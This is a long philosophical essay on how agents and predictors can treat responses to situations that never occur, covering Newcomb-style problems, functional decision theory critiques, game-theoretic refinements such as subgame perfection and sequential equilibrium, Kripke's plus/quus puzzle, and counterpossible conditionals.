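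Relying on proofs provides some protection. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that, like the one in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, takes the action with the best provable result. Most of the "if" statements it proves have false premises, since it takes only one action, but acting on a statement makes its premise true. A traveller who reasoned like this could mistake the sign for himself only after proving that he was going to pay, which a consistent agent of this kind can't do in time to use the proof. Nesov reasonably calls relying on this "a bit flimsy", since the agent is safe only because it fails to prove in time what it will do.

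The protection disappears if the agent acts on probabilities instead of proofs. A commenter under Slepnev's post imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is 99% confident of two statements, "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5", so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements turn out to be true, the first because its "if" part is false. The agent has given up 995, but checking its beliefs against the facts would never reveal the mistake.

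Nesov doesn't claim to have solved this. His method makes it easy to compare responses once the agent has found the right holes, but it doesn't provide a way to identify them.

### Agents that do the opposite of what they are told

The driver can make a correct forecast about a never-payer. But a predictor that has to announce its forecast can't forecast some agents correctly. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a green light and a red light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. It would be easy to build such a box, or to write a program that outputs 0 when told it will output 1 and 1 when told it will output 0, and determinism doesn't rule out either.

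The box has a definite response to each input: it flashes red on "green" and green on "red". A predictor can know this and still have no true prediction to give the box. Leong's definition covers this case. The predictor can't say "green" and be right with this box, but it can with a box that flashes whatever colour it is given. So the input "green" makes sense, and the first box's response to it is red.

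Extra computing power wouldn't help the predictor, because the box always acts after hearing the prediction. In an older version, which Michael Scriven published in 1965, the device has the same information as the predictor and simulates the predictor's calculation instead of being told the result. It then does the opposite, so it matters which of them finishes first. Ismael concludes from the puzzle that determinism doesn't imply that something inside the universe could predict everything in it. A list of past events fixes what happens next only if those are all the events there are, and no part of the universe can ever know that.

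This is why a perfect predictor can't generally reveal its forecasts. The transparent Newcomb problem avoids the difficulty because, as a commenter under *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* notes, the predictor can leave B empty even if the agent then takes B alone. But an agent can still exploit what the contents of B reveal, even without being contrary. Arbital describes an agent that has until the end of the day to choose. It resolves to take B alone if the S&P 500 share index rises that day, and otherwise to take both. If it finds B full, it can infer that the index will rise and spend the day buying options that may earn it far more than a million dollars.

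Some proposed agents follow the *chicken rule*, which comes up in the comments on *Controlling Constant Programs*. An agent that follows this rule immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If its reasoning is consistent, it never proves this about any action, so it can consider all its options without running into a contradiction. The commenter with the pudding example uses this rule against Leong. It is literally true that the agent would take an action if it proved that it wouldn't, even though it never gets into that state. But the state is a step in the agent's own reasoning and doesn't depend on anything arriving from outside, which suggests that "input" is too narrow a word for what the agent responds to. Leong could perhaps widen it to include internal states, though it would then be harder to say which of them a predictor is asking about.

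### Which assumption to drop

Leong argues in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* that comparing the two responses to a full box B requires relaxing some part of the problem, because a perfect predictor never fills box B for an agent that would take both boxes. People usually relax the assumption that the agent is really there, so that "you see a full box" can also mean that the predictor is simulating you seeing one. Leong thinks this choice is a social convention that no mathematical argument could establish.

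Which choice does better depends on the convention. If we suppose that the agent may be only a simulation, a policy of taking box B alone does far better. If we suppose that box B really is full and the predictor may have made a mistake this once, taking both boxes gets an extra $1,000.

The program that a reader wrote in reply, to show that taking both boxes is consistent, was in Haskell. In Python, such a program could look like this:

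```
def agent(box):
    return "both"

def play():
    forecast = agent("full")
    box = "full" if forecast == "B alone" else "empty"
    return box, agent(box)
```

It returns an empty box and the choice "both" without contradiction. It calls the agent twice, and only the second call is about the real box. Leong accepted this interpretation of the problem but thought it needed a justification. The reader then decided that the two of them agreed after all, and that Leong was justifying what everyone was already doing.

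In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong looks at how readers use a problem's wording to infer what to hold fixed. "The box in front of you contains $1 million" might describe only what actually happens, or it might be true whatever the agent chooses. "The box contains either $0 or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" makes it much clearer that the $1 million applies only to this case. "Omega is a perfect predictor" sounds as though it applies to every choice, but if an infallible source tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly, that might be true only of the choice you really make.

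He recognises that this counts against his earlier proposal to erase information from a problem until more than one choice is consistent with it (*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, 2019). If the problem's wording already indicates which facts hold throughout, there may be nothing to erase.

Leong is probably right about how people read these puzzles, but the convention affects only what the puzzle means. If a driver decides whom to rescue by working out how each traveller would respond to seeing the town, whether a traveller passes that test doesn't depend on how readers interpret the story.

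### Source code that depends on the policy

Jessica Taylor, who also writes about decision theory for AI agents, sees no great difficulty in asking what the never-payer would do in town. If an agent is a program, its output for a sensory input it never receives is an ordinary logical fact. Asking what would happen if he paid is harder, because it means supposing that the same program gives a different output for the same input.

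Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed before acting and gets X, as it should. It would still like to say that it could have taken action Y. But a world where A returns Y for those observations is as contradictory as one where a driver who predicts perfectly takes someone who would never pay to town.

One response is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, saying that the robot "could" have done something means only that, before it acted, it didn't know whether it would. Taylor used to hold this view, but she objects that someone who knows more than the robot doesn't share its uncertainty, so the two may be unable to agree on whether it chose well.

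She now prefers to say that the source code depends on the policy. If the robot had taken Y on being told that its code was A, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have learned that instead. So no program has to return two different outputs. In the hitchhiker case, if the never-payer had paid, he would have been a different program, the driver would have read a different face, and he would have been in town without contradiction. The drawback is that what an agent observes can depend on how it would respond afterwards. The view also requires supposing a different past, since if the code had been B, the programmers must have written B.

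Taylor concedes that it isn't clear which program B is, and Abram Demski argued that this could lead to bad decisions. Suppose a robot has learned over many trials that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite that experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be a very strange one where going right pays $100, in which case the robot would go right. Demski adds that many possible programs have exceptions, such as one that goes right whenever it has done so on less than a tenth of its turns. If even a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are much richer than the real one, the robot will keep finding one it would rather be in, and it may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski says that his account of how the robot would reason is not rigorous.

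Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is stranger, because the robot then has to imagine that a program which always picks the larger amount picks $5 over $10. It is easier to imagine that the robot has a different program and wasn't simply maximising money.

Another commenter suggested using the program A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of her proposal that changes the code as little as possible. It keeps the imagined world close to the real one, and the never-payer who pays is then the same traveller with one response changed. But Taylor also warned that adding special cases to the code can be a stupid way to imagine acting differently, and that someone could devise a problem to punish it. For example, if a predictor penalised any program with an odd exception, the robot would expect Y to go badly because it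 had imagined choosing Y by adding such an exception.

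## What game theory says of moves that are never reached

Leong's never-payer has a response for a town he will never see. Game theorists routinely give their players such responses, but they disagree about what the responses mean.

Pacuit and Roy (2012) use a three-move game in *Epistemic Game Theory* to explain one of the disagreements. Ann moves first and can either stop, which ends the game with $2 for each player, or continue. If she continues, Bob can either stop, which ends the game with $1 for each player, or continue. If he continues, Ann moves again, and the players get nothing if she stops or $3 each if she continues. Both players know the rules and see every move.

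A strategy must specify a choice for every point where the player could have to move. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) stress in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* that this includes points the strategy itself rules out, so Ann's strategy must specify a last move even if she stops immediately. She has four strategies and Bob has two. The table shows what each player gets.

| Ann's strategy | If Bob would stop | If Bob would continue |
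|---|---|---|
| Stop first, stop last | $2 | $2 |
| Stop first, continue last | $2 | $2 |
| Continue first, stop last | $1 | $0 |
| Continue both times | $1 | $3 |

Suppose Ann's strategy is to stop both times and Bob's is to stop. Ann gets $2 by stopping at her first move. She would get only $1 by continuing, because Bob would then stop. Bob would be right to stop, because otherwise Ann would stop at her last move and leave him with nothing. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. Bob's stop and Ann's second stop never happen, but they still keep both players from getting $3, much as the always-both agent's response to a full box keeps the box empty.

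The problem is Ann's last move, where she would give up $3. *Backward induction* rules out such moves by working back from the end of the game. Ann would continue at her last move, since $3 is more than nothing. Bob would therefore continue, and so Ann continues at the start. Reinhard Selten proposed accepting only *subgame perfect* equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply from every point onward, whether or not play reaches that point. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) proves that backward induction finds exactly these equilibria.

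Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if only the Nash equilibria matter, a strategy could leave out any move that the player's own earlier moves rule out, since such a move never affects the outcome. Ann's first two strategies would then merge into the single plan "stop". But nobody could tell whether Bob's threat to stop makes sense, because that depends on what Ann would do afterwards.

### A slip of the hand

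In 1975, Selten suggested that a player might reach any point by mistake. Suppose that a player who intends one move makes the other 1% of the time, as if their hand had trembled. If Ann and Bob both intend to stop, play still reaches Ann's last move once in 10,000 games. She then chooses between $3 and nothing, so she should intend to continue. This makes continuing worth 0.99 × $3 = $2.97 to Bob, compared with $1 for stopping. Continuing at the start is then worth about $2.95 to Ann, compared with $2 for stopping, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everybody to stop.

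Selten then lets the chance of error shrink towards zero. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of some sequence of equilibria in these games. Leong's driver who picks up everyone one time in 10,000 serves the same purpose as these errors.

Suppose Bob was sure that Ann would stop, but she continues. On Selten's account, he concludes that she continued by mistake. Mistakes at different points are independent, so he learns nothing from this one about her next move. He should expect her to continue at the end and continue himself.

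That is reasonable after one slip, but not after many. Robert Rosenthal's *centipede game* shows why. Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue, and the total prize grows as they go on, but each player would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next move. In a four-move version, with Ann's payoff first, stopping at successive moves gives ($2, $1), ($1, $4), ($4, $3) and ($3, $6), and never stopping gives ($6, $5). Bob would stop at the last move to get $6 instead of $5, so Ann would stop before him, and so on back to the start, where Ann stops and takes $2. (A known limit on the nested simulations ruined cooperation for the same reason.)

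In a much longer version of the game, Ann might continue five times. If each was an independent 1% slip, the chance of all five was one in ten billion. Even if Bob initially saw only a one-in-a-million chance that Ann always means to continue, that explanation would now be about 10,000 times likelier than five slips. Yet in the subgame perfect equilibrium, as Osborne and Rubinstein note, each player still expects the other to stop at the next opportunity, however often the other has continued. Assuming independent slips gives every unreached move a meaning, but only if the players learn nothing about each other from earlier moves.

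### What the other players believe

Ariel Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists describe strategies as plans of action but don't use them that way. On his reading, an equilibrium strategy includes both the plan and the considerations that make it a good one. If Ann's strategy is "stop first, continue last", her plan is just to stop. "Continue last" is what Bob believes she would do if she departed from her plan.

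This explains why game theorists need the extra instruction. It also makes the unreached move easier to understand, because Bob can have the belief now even if the move never happens. Osborne and Rubinstein describe two awkward consequences. Ann can choose a plan, but it is odd to say that she chooses Bob's beliefs. And if there is a third player, Carol, Ann's strategy still gives only one instruction at each point, so Bob and Carol must believe the same thing about what Ann would do after a deviation.

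On this reading, Bob already has a belief about what Ann will do next if she surprises him, but that belief may be foolish. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a chain store that has branches in several cities and faces one possible competitor in each. The store gets 5 in a city where the competitor stays out, 2 if the competitor enters and the store cooperates, and 0 if the competitor enters and the store fights. A competitor wants to enter if the store will cooperate, but not if it will fight. In the last city the store has no reason to fight, so by backward induction it never fights and every competitor enters. With 20 cities, the store earns 40. If fighting the first five entrants would scare off the other fifteen, it could earn 75. But in the subgame perfect equilibrium, a competitor who has watched the store fight every previous entrant still believes that it will cooperate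 next time. The instruction to cooperate after all those fights looks much less sensible as the competitor's belief than it did as part of the store's plan.

Rubinstein's reading also fits poorly with a predictor. If the always-both agent's response to a full box were only what the predictor believes about it, the predictor could never be wrong. But a 99% accurate predictor is wrong one time in a hundred, so there must be some fact about the agent that makes the forecast right or wrong.

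### Aumann and Stalnaker

Robert Aumann and Robert Stalnaker both treat "Ann would continue at her last move" as a conditional statement about Ann, but they reached opposite results about backward induction. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, observes that deciding what to do always involves thinking about situations one knows will never arise.

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Aumann, 1994) proved that players reach the backward-induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge. Aumann calls a player rational at a point if they don't know of another strategy that would earn them more from there on. His theorem requires this at every point, including points the player knows won't be reached. In the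 three-move game, Ann would continue at the end because she is rational. Bob knows this, so he would continue. Ann knows that, so she continues at the start.

Stalnaker's counterexample uses the same game. Ann's strategy is "stop first, continue last" and Bob's is "stop". Both players know both strategies. Ann is right to stop, because continuing would get her $1 instead of $2. To judge whether Bob's choice is rational, Stalnaker looks at the closest state in which Bob gets to move. In that state, Ann has just done something Bob was sure she wouldn't do, and he is no longer certain how she would play at the end. He doesn't know that continuing would earn him more, because she might then stop and leave him with nothing, so stopping is rational. Ann's last move is rational too, because she would take the $3. Both players are rational at every point, and both know it, but they get $2 each instead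 of $3.

Aumann would not count this Bob as rational. Bob knows before anyone moves that Ann would continue at the end, so he also knows that continuing at his own move would earn him $3. The two theorems don't conflict, because Aumann judges Bob's unmade move by what Bob knows at the start, while Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe once he got there. Joseph Halpern found the condition that separates them, which Pacuit and Roy state formally. If a surprise never leads players to consider possible any later course of play they had ruled out, rationality in Stalnaker's sense also leads to backward induction.

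Stalnaker seems right about the conditional. People who reach a decision use the beliefs they have then, and a surprise should change those beliefs. But his definition of rationality is easy to satisfy, since Bob needs only to think it possible that Ann will stop. If Bob cares about his average winnings and gives probability p to Ann's continuing at the end, continuing is worth $3p. He should stop only if p is below 1/3, so after one odd move he would have to think Ann more than twice as likely to throw away $3 as not to.

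Samet (2005), in *Counterfactuals in wonderland*, explains that Aumann's players stay on the backward-induction path because each knows that, if they left it, everyone would follow the backward-induction path from the new point on. Aumann's theorem therefore requires that a deviation by Ann would not shake anyone's confidence in her. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that full common knowledge of rationality isn't needed. It is enough for each player to know that the players are rational at later points, even if they weren't at earlier ones. They treat each point as having its own player, which makes it easier to ignore past mistakes. But when Ann moves twice, her first move may be the best evidence Bob has about her second.

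In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) avoids the dispute for that game by assuming only that it is common knowledge at the start that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Suppose the third move were the furthest that play could get in the four-move version. Ann would stop there, and Bob would get $3. But Bob, moving just before her, would know that play would end on her move and could get $4 by stopping first, so play could not reach the third move. The same argument rules out every move except the first, and it doesn't depend on what a player would do at a point that play never reaches.

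Aumann notes that the method doesn't work for every game. In Stalnaker's version of the three-move game, play reaches only Ann's first move, where she chooses rationally, but the outcome isn't the one that backward induction gives. In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno nonetheless proposes describing only what rational players actually do, with beliefs only at the points they reach. If Ann stops because she thinks Bob would stop, her belief explains her choice even if there is no fact about what Bob would have done. This approach is the closest that game theory comes to Achmiz's remark that his response to an event that never occurs is nothing, but it leaves open whether Ann was right about Bob.

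### Dividing zero by zero

A surprised player also faces a problem in the mathematics of probability. The usual definition of the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If Bob was certain that Ann would stop, he gave probability 0 to her continuing the first time, and so also to her continuing both times. The probability that she will continue at the end, given that she has continued once, is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Bob's initial beliefs don't imply anything about what he should believe after she has continued once.

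Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same problem in an agent's beliefs about itself. A deterministic agent that knows its situation well enough gives probability zero to every act it won't take, so evidential decision theory would have to divide by zero to evaluate those acts. Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do avoids this but can produce a misleading answer. Suppose the agent would take the best act only if cosmic rays had scrambled its circuits. If it takes that act, it is probably damaged and should pay to be reset, so the act looks bad. Trembles have the same drawback, because what a tremble shows about a player depends on its cause.

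One repair is to stop defining conditional probabilities as ratios. Karl Popper took P(A | B) as basic, for any A and B, and laid down rules it must obey. Such *Popper functions* can give a definite value to P(A | B) even when B has probability zero. In the 1950s, the mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed a similar theory in which one first specifies which events can serve as conditions. Game theorists use a version called a *conditional probability system*, which gives a player a full set of beliefs for each event they might learn. The main rule connecting these beliefs is that, if A is part of B and B is part of C,

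P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C)

Let C be everything that could happen, B the event that Ann continues at the start, and A the event that she continues both times. Bob is certain that she will stop at the start, so P(B | C) = 0 and P(A | C) = 0. Suppose he also has P(A | B) = 3/4. The rule then requires 0 = 3/4 × 0, which is true. If Ann surprises him by continuing, then continuing is worth 3/4 × $3 = $2.25 to him, and he continues. But P(A | B) = 1/4 also satisfies the rule, and with that belief continuing is worth only $0.75, so he stops. The repair allows Bob to have a belief after a surprise but does not determine which one.

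David Kreps and Robert Wilson restricted the choice in 1982. In their *sequential equilibrium*, beliefs after a surprise must be *consistent*, meaning that they are the limit of beliefs that Bayes's rule gives when every move has some positive probability. Suppose Ann can continue by pressing either a red or a green button, and Bob sees only that she pressed one. She plans to press neither. Imagine that she presses red by mistake with probability 3/n and green with probability 1/n. As n grows, both chances shrink to zero, but Bayes's rule always gives Bob the same belief that she pressed red:

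(3/n) / (3/n + 1/n) = 3/4

So 3/4 is a consistent belief. If the chances were 1/n for red and 1/n² for green, Bob's belief that Ann pressed red would have a limit of 1. Consistency allows many beliefs about which button she pressed, because nothing in the game determines which mistake is more likely. Consistency is much stricter about her future moves. Mistakes at different points are independent, so Bob must expect Ann to return to her equilibrium strategy, as he must on Selten's account. A conditional probability system allows him to doubt that she will.

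### What should the surprised player conclude?

In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) holds that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and their policy for revising them after surprising information. The important question is therefore which policy to use. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant approach relies on *strong belief*, a belief that a player keeps until they learn something that contradicts it. Under this approach, a player, Bob, should keep believing that another player, Ann, is rational as long as her behaviour has some rational explanation.

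In the three-move game, Ann's first move has an easy explanation: she gave up a guaranteed $2 because she hoped that both of them would continue and get $3. Bob should conclude that she was wrong about what he would do, not that she would choose nothing over $3. He then continues, so the outcome in Stalnaker's counterexample no longer occurs.

The centipede game is harder. If Bob gets to move at all, it can't have been common knowledge that both players are rational. By the payoffs above, continuing gets him $3 if Ann stops next and $6 if she continues and he then stops, so he should continue if he thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that she will continue again. That would be plausible if she slips repeatedly or has a habit of cooperating. But Ann may also be rational and believe that Bob is. She may expect him to continue because she thinks he is counting on her to continue again, while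 she plans to stop at her next move and take $4. If Bob explains her move this way, he should stop now. So strong belief recovers the backward-induction outcome here, but only if Bob prefers the explanation that credits Ann with the most reasoning, and someone who has played against real people might well prefer another.

A player can also surprise herself. Suppose that Ann intended to stop at the start and now finds herself at her last move. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) separates what a player does from her plan, which it describes as her beliefs about her own behaviour. With this distinction, Ann can conclude that she continued without meaning to, and Bob can ask whether she meant to. A slip gives Ann no reason to distrust her judgement about what to do next, but she may have a reason if she changed her mind and forgot, or if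 something has damaged her.

All of these explanations assume that Ann did continue. Game theorists normally assume that players in a game like this see every earlier move correctly, so a player who reaches an unexpected point can question everything except whether play has reached it. But a program whose code always makes it stop at its first move has reason to question that too. If it receives a record of a game in which it continued, the record may be false, as it was for philh's tit-for-tat program, or a predictor may be testing how it would play from there. In this game the program doesn't need to find out which, provided it wants the real players to do well. Continuing at the last move is better than stopping if the game is real, and it also gives a predictor a reason to let the game get that far.

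## What could make an unmade response a fact

Game theorists include a last move in Ann's strategy whether or not she ever makes it. Said Achmiz would object that a move she never makes doesn't exist. In his view, an agent has no response to something it never sees, just as a function that nobody calls returns neither 0 nor 1.

Returning a value is an event that happens on some machine at some time, so Achmiz is right that f never returns a value for "green sky" if nobody runs it on that input. Vladimir Nesov is also right that f has a value for that input, because a function assigns a value to each input whether or not anyone runs it, and this assignment isn't an event. Similarly, a shop that charges $2 a metre for ribbon has a price of $74 for a 37-metre length, even if it has never sold one.

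Achmiz is therefore right about more than wording. If the agent never responds, nobody experiences responding, and the agent has done nothing to praise or blame. Nesov is right about what a predictor needs. The forecast that the always-both agent would take both boxes on seeing B full can be correct even though the agent never does so, because the forecast is about what the agent would do, not what it does. Achmiz allowed that "if it did happen, what would be your response?" is a reasonable question, as long as the answer assumes that the event really happens.

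Sometimes "nothing" is the right answer for another reason. Nesov stipulated that f gives an output for every input, but many programs don't:

```
def h(text):
    while text == "green sky":
        pass
    return 0
```

If h were called on "green sky", it would loop forever, so it has no value there. A predictor that simulates h on this text will also run forever. No general method can detect every such case in advance, because no algorithm can tell for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop (the *halting problem*). A real agent that got stuck in front of two boxes would still do something, even if it only stood there. A complete policy for such an agent has to include a time limit and what happens when time runs out.

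### Plus and quus

The 37-metre ribbon has a price because the shop has a pricing rule, but it is harder to say what makes the shop's rule that one and not another. If the shop has never sold more than 30 metres at once, its sales fit "$2 a metre" and "$2 a metre up to 30 metres, and $5 for anything longer" equally well.

Saul Kripke raised this problem about addition in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition of his rival function, *quus*:

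- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked to add 68 and 57, and answers 125. A sceptic tells them that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" they have always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and every sum they have ever done fits both functions. Remembering that they learned a general instruction for adding doesn't help, since the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

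The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anyone means by "+", but doubts whether this person's "+" stands for addition. Nesov's argument leaves the same kind of question open. If an agent is an instance of f, its response to "green sky" is 0. But a physical agent is a brain or a set of circuits, and something has to make it an instance of f rather than of a function that differs from f only on texts the agent never receives.

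The always-B and matching agents are already such a pair. With a perfect predictor, nothing they ever do tells them apart.

### What dispositions can settle

The obvious answer is that the two agents are disposed to do different things. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile because of its structure. Likewise, the always-B agent's current structure would lead it to take B alone if it found B empty. Parfit's driver seems to detect something like this when he reads the traveller's face.

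Kripke argued that dispositions can't determine what someone means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the debate that followed, much of it about finite capacity. Jones can add small numbers, but some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that will never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be the same there as here, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers. With a brain like that she could beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say on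 that basis that she has the potential to be world champion.

Boghossian seems right about Jones, but his point is only a small problem for predictors. It means that a physical agent has no response to some inputs for which f has a value, such as a text with more letters than there are atoms in the galaxy, but seeing a full box is well within anyone's capacity.

Mistakes cause a different problem. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. Most people would say he is adding badly, but if he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, he is computing some other function perfectly. Jared Warren's remedy is to count only what people stably do in normal conditions, for instance when they aren't drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who reliably gives the sum might still mean a function like quus and be getting it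 wrong. Ruling this out seems to require saying that in normal conditions she means addition, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain. Kripke also complained that a disposition determines only what Jones *will* answer, not what she *should* answer given what she means.

A predictor can correctly forecast that Smith would answer 28 without knowing what Smith should answer. Suppose a machine runs f but has a loose connection that makes it output 1 whenever the text contains "green". The value of f("green sky") is still 0, but this machine would output 1, so a predictor that read only the code would be wrong. Dispositions are therefore a good answer to "What would this agent do?", even if they are a poor answer to Kripke. They don't settle whether the machine is computing f with a fault or correctly computing a different function. Functional decision theory may need that settled,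 because under it an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of *its* function.

David Lewis thought that the world helps to settle such questions. Adding continues in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding doesn't, so addition is the more natural thing to intend. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could apply both to the properties in laws of nature and to functions in arithmetic. Even if it could, an agent might have an odd exception built into it. A programmer can write quus in two lines, and a predictor that assumed the program was adding would be wrong about its output for 68 and 57.

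### Is the predictor running the agent's algorithm?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill raises a similar problem for the theory. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the foreign sign means what ours does, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result. If the sign marks a positive number in that country, the calculator does what ours does in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone interprets their outputs. The same would then be true of an agent and a predictor that simulates it, so functional decision theory would recommend one box on one interpretation and two boxes on another.

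A defender can reply that the choice of notation doesn't affect what anyone can infer. Someone who sees 7336 on our calculator knows that the foreign one, given the same sum, shows −7336. A predictor that writes "2" when it expects the agent to take one box can still fill the box correctly. Relabelling doesn't change how the money depends on the agent's output, which is what matters.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, so it isn't a copy of the agent under any labels. They would represent the opponent's move as depending on the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. They say they don't know how to construct such a representation in general, for example when the opponent's program is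 in another language or somebody has scrambled it.

MacAskill expects dependence between different algorithms to be as indeterminate as sameness. Relabelling also doesn't answer his other argument. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if someone can map its states onto the algorithm's steps. So many mappings are possible that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's reasoning. If it did, an agent that supposed its output were different would also have to suppose that the economy were different.

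Unmade responses can help determine whether a process runs a given function. Suppose it counts as running the function only if it would also have gone through the right steps for inputs it never receives. Someone might pair last year's movements in the economy with the agent's steps on seeing a full box. But the economy wouldn't have gone through the steps for an empty box if someone had given it the corresponding input, and it probably has no such input. This test would exclude most accidental matches, though not MacAskill's foreign calculator, which passes it on both interpretations.

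MacAskill's criticism is harder to answer when the predictor is crude. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also, through some mechanism, puts money in the box. Functional decision theory treats this link as merely statistical and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the mechanism includes an onlooker who notices the condition, expects the person to take one box and puts the money in. MacAskill assumes the theory would now recommend one box, so its advice must change suddenly at some point between a simple mechanism and a sophisticated onlooker. A defender could say that the onlooker makes no difference, because the onlooker responds to the condition and not to anything like the agent's reasoning. But predictors can follow an agent's reasoning more or less closely, and nobody has said how closely they must follow it for the theory to recommend one box.

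### Supposing that a program gives a different answer

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that an agent using the theory must suppose something mathematically false, namely that a function returns "B alone" for an input on which it actually returns "both". Jessica Taylor also found this supposition harder to make sense of than an agent's response to an input it never receives.

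MacAskill thinks that taking such a supposition seriously requires imagining far too much. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 may have no atoms, and therefore no boxes. Schwarz notes that an agent would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic while making the supposition, even though arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. The agent's probabilities would then break the ordinary rule that anything that follows from a certainty is also certain.

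Schwarz also asks what happens to the function's other outputs. Suppose the always-both function returned "B alone" for a full box. It would then be the matching policy if it still returned "both" for an empty box, and the always-B policy if that answer changed too. The supposition doesn't determine which, for the same reason that a list of past sums doesn't determine whether someone means plus or quus. Against the 99% predictor, the difference is worth only $10. But Schwarz worries that if other outputs can change too, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because a different act is advantageous in a different problem.

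Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses B alone in this problem". Agents of that kind are possible, so the agent doesn't have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. This suggestion resembles Taylor's proposal that an agent's source code depends on its policy, and both raise the question of which other agent to imagine being.

### Are all statements about the impossible true?

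Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of "if it were so" statements. "If it hadn't snowed, the train would have been on time" is true if the train is on time in all the possible worlds that are most like ours among those where it didn't snow. If the "if" part is impossible, there is no possible world where it holds and the "then" part fails, so the statement is true however absurd it is. "Every unicorn is hornless" is true for the same reason, because there are no unicorns. When a program in fact returns "both", it is impossible for it to return B alone. On this account, "if the program returned B alone, the box would be full" and "if the program returned B alone, the box would be empty" are then both true, so an agent can't choose by comparing them.

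An agent may know that something will never happen even though it could have happened, so fewer statements are counterpossibles than one might expect. A predictor that never errs could still have erred, just as someone who never lies could have lied. So "If the always-both agent saw a full box, it would take both" is an ordinary statement about worlds where the predictor errs. It is a counterpossible only if the predictor *couldn't* have erred.

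In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Timothy Williamson defends the standard account, arguing that it is simple and fits the way mathematicians reason. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician can argue that if p were the largest, p! + 1 would be prime, since none of the primes up to p divides it. (Here p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p.) But p! + 1 would also be composite, since it is larger than p. The proof needs both conditionals, although their conclusions contradict each other.

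Many counterpossibles nevertheless sound false, such as "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared." Williamson thinks we imagine Hobbes at work in his room, decide that the children would not have cared, and automatically reject the claim that they would have. This habit is reliable when the thing we imagine is possible, but it can mislead us when the thing is impossible. For example, "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false because consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one as well, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290.

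Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, trust the ordinary verdict about the children. They add impossible worlds to the account, including worlds where a statement is true and its logical consequences aren't. If every possible world counts as closer than any impossible one, nothing changes for possible suppositions. But someone who supposes an impossibility can no longer assume that everything that follows logically from it would also be true. Williamson objects that mathematicians draw such consequences all the time without asking which impossible worlds are closest.

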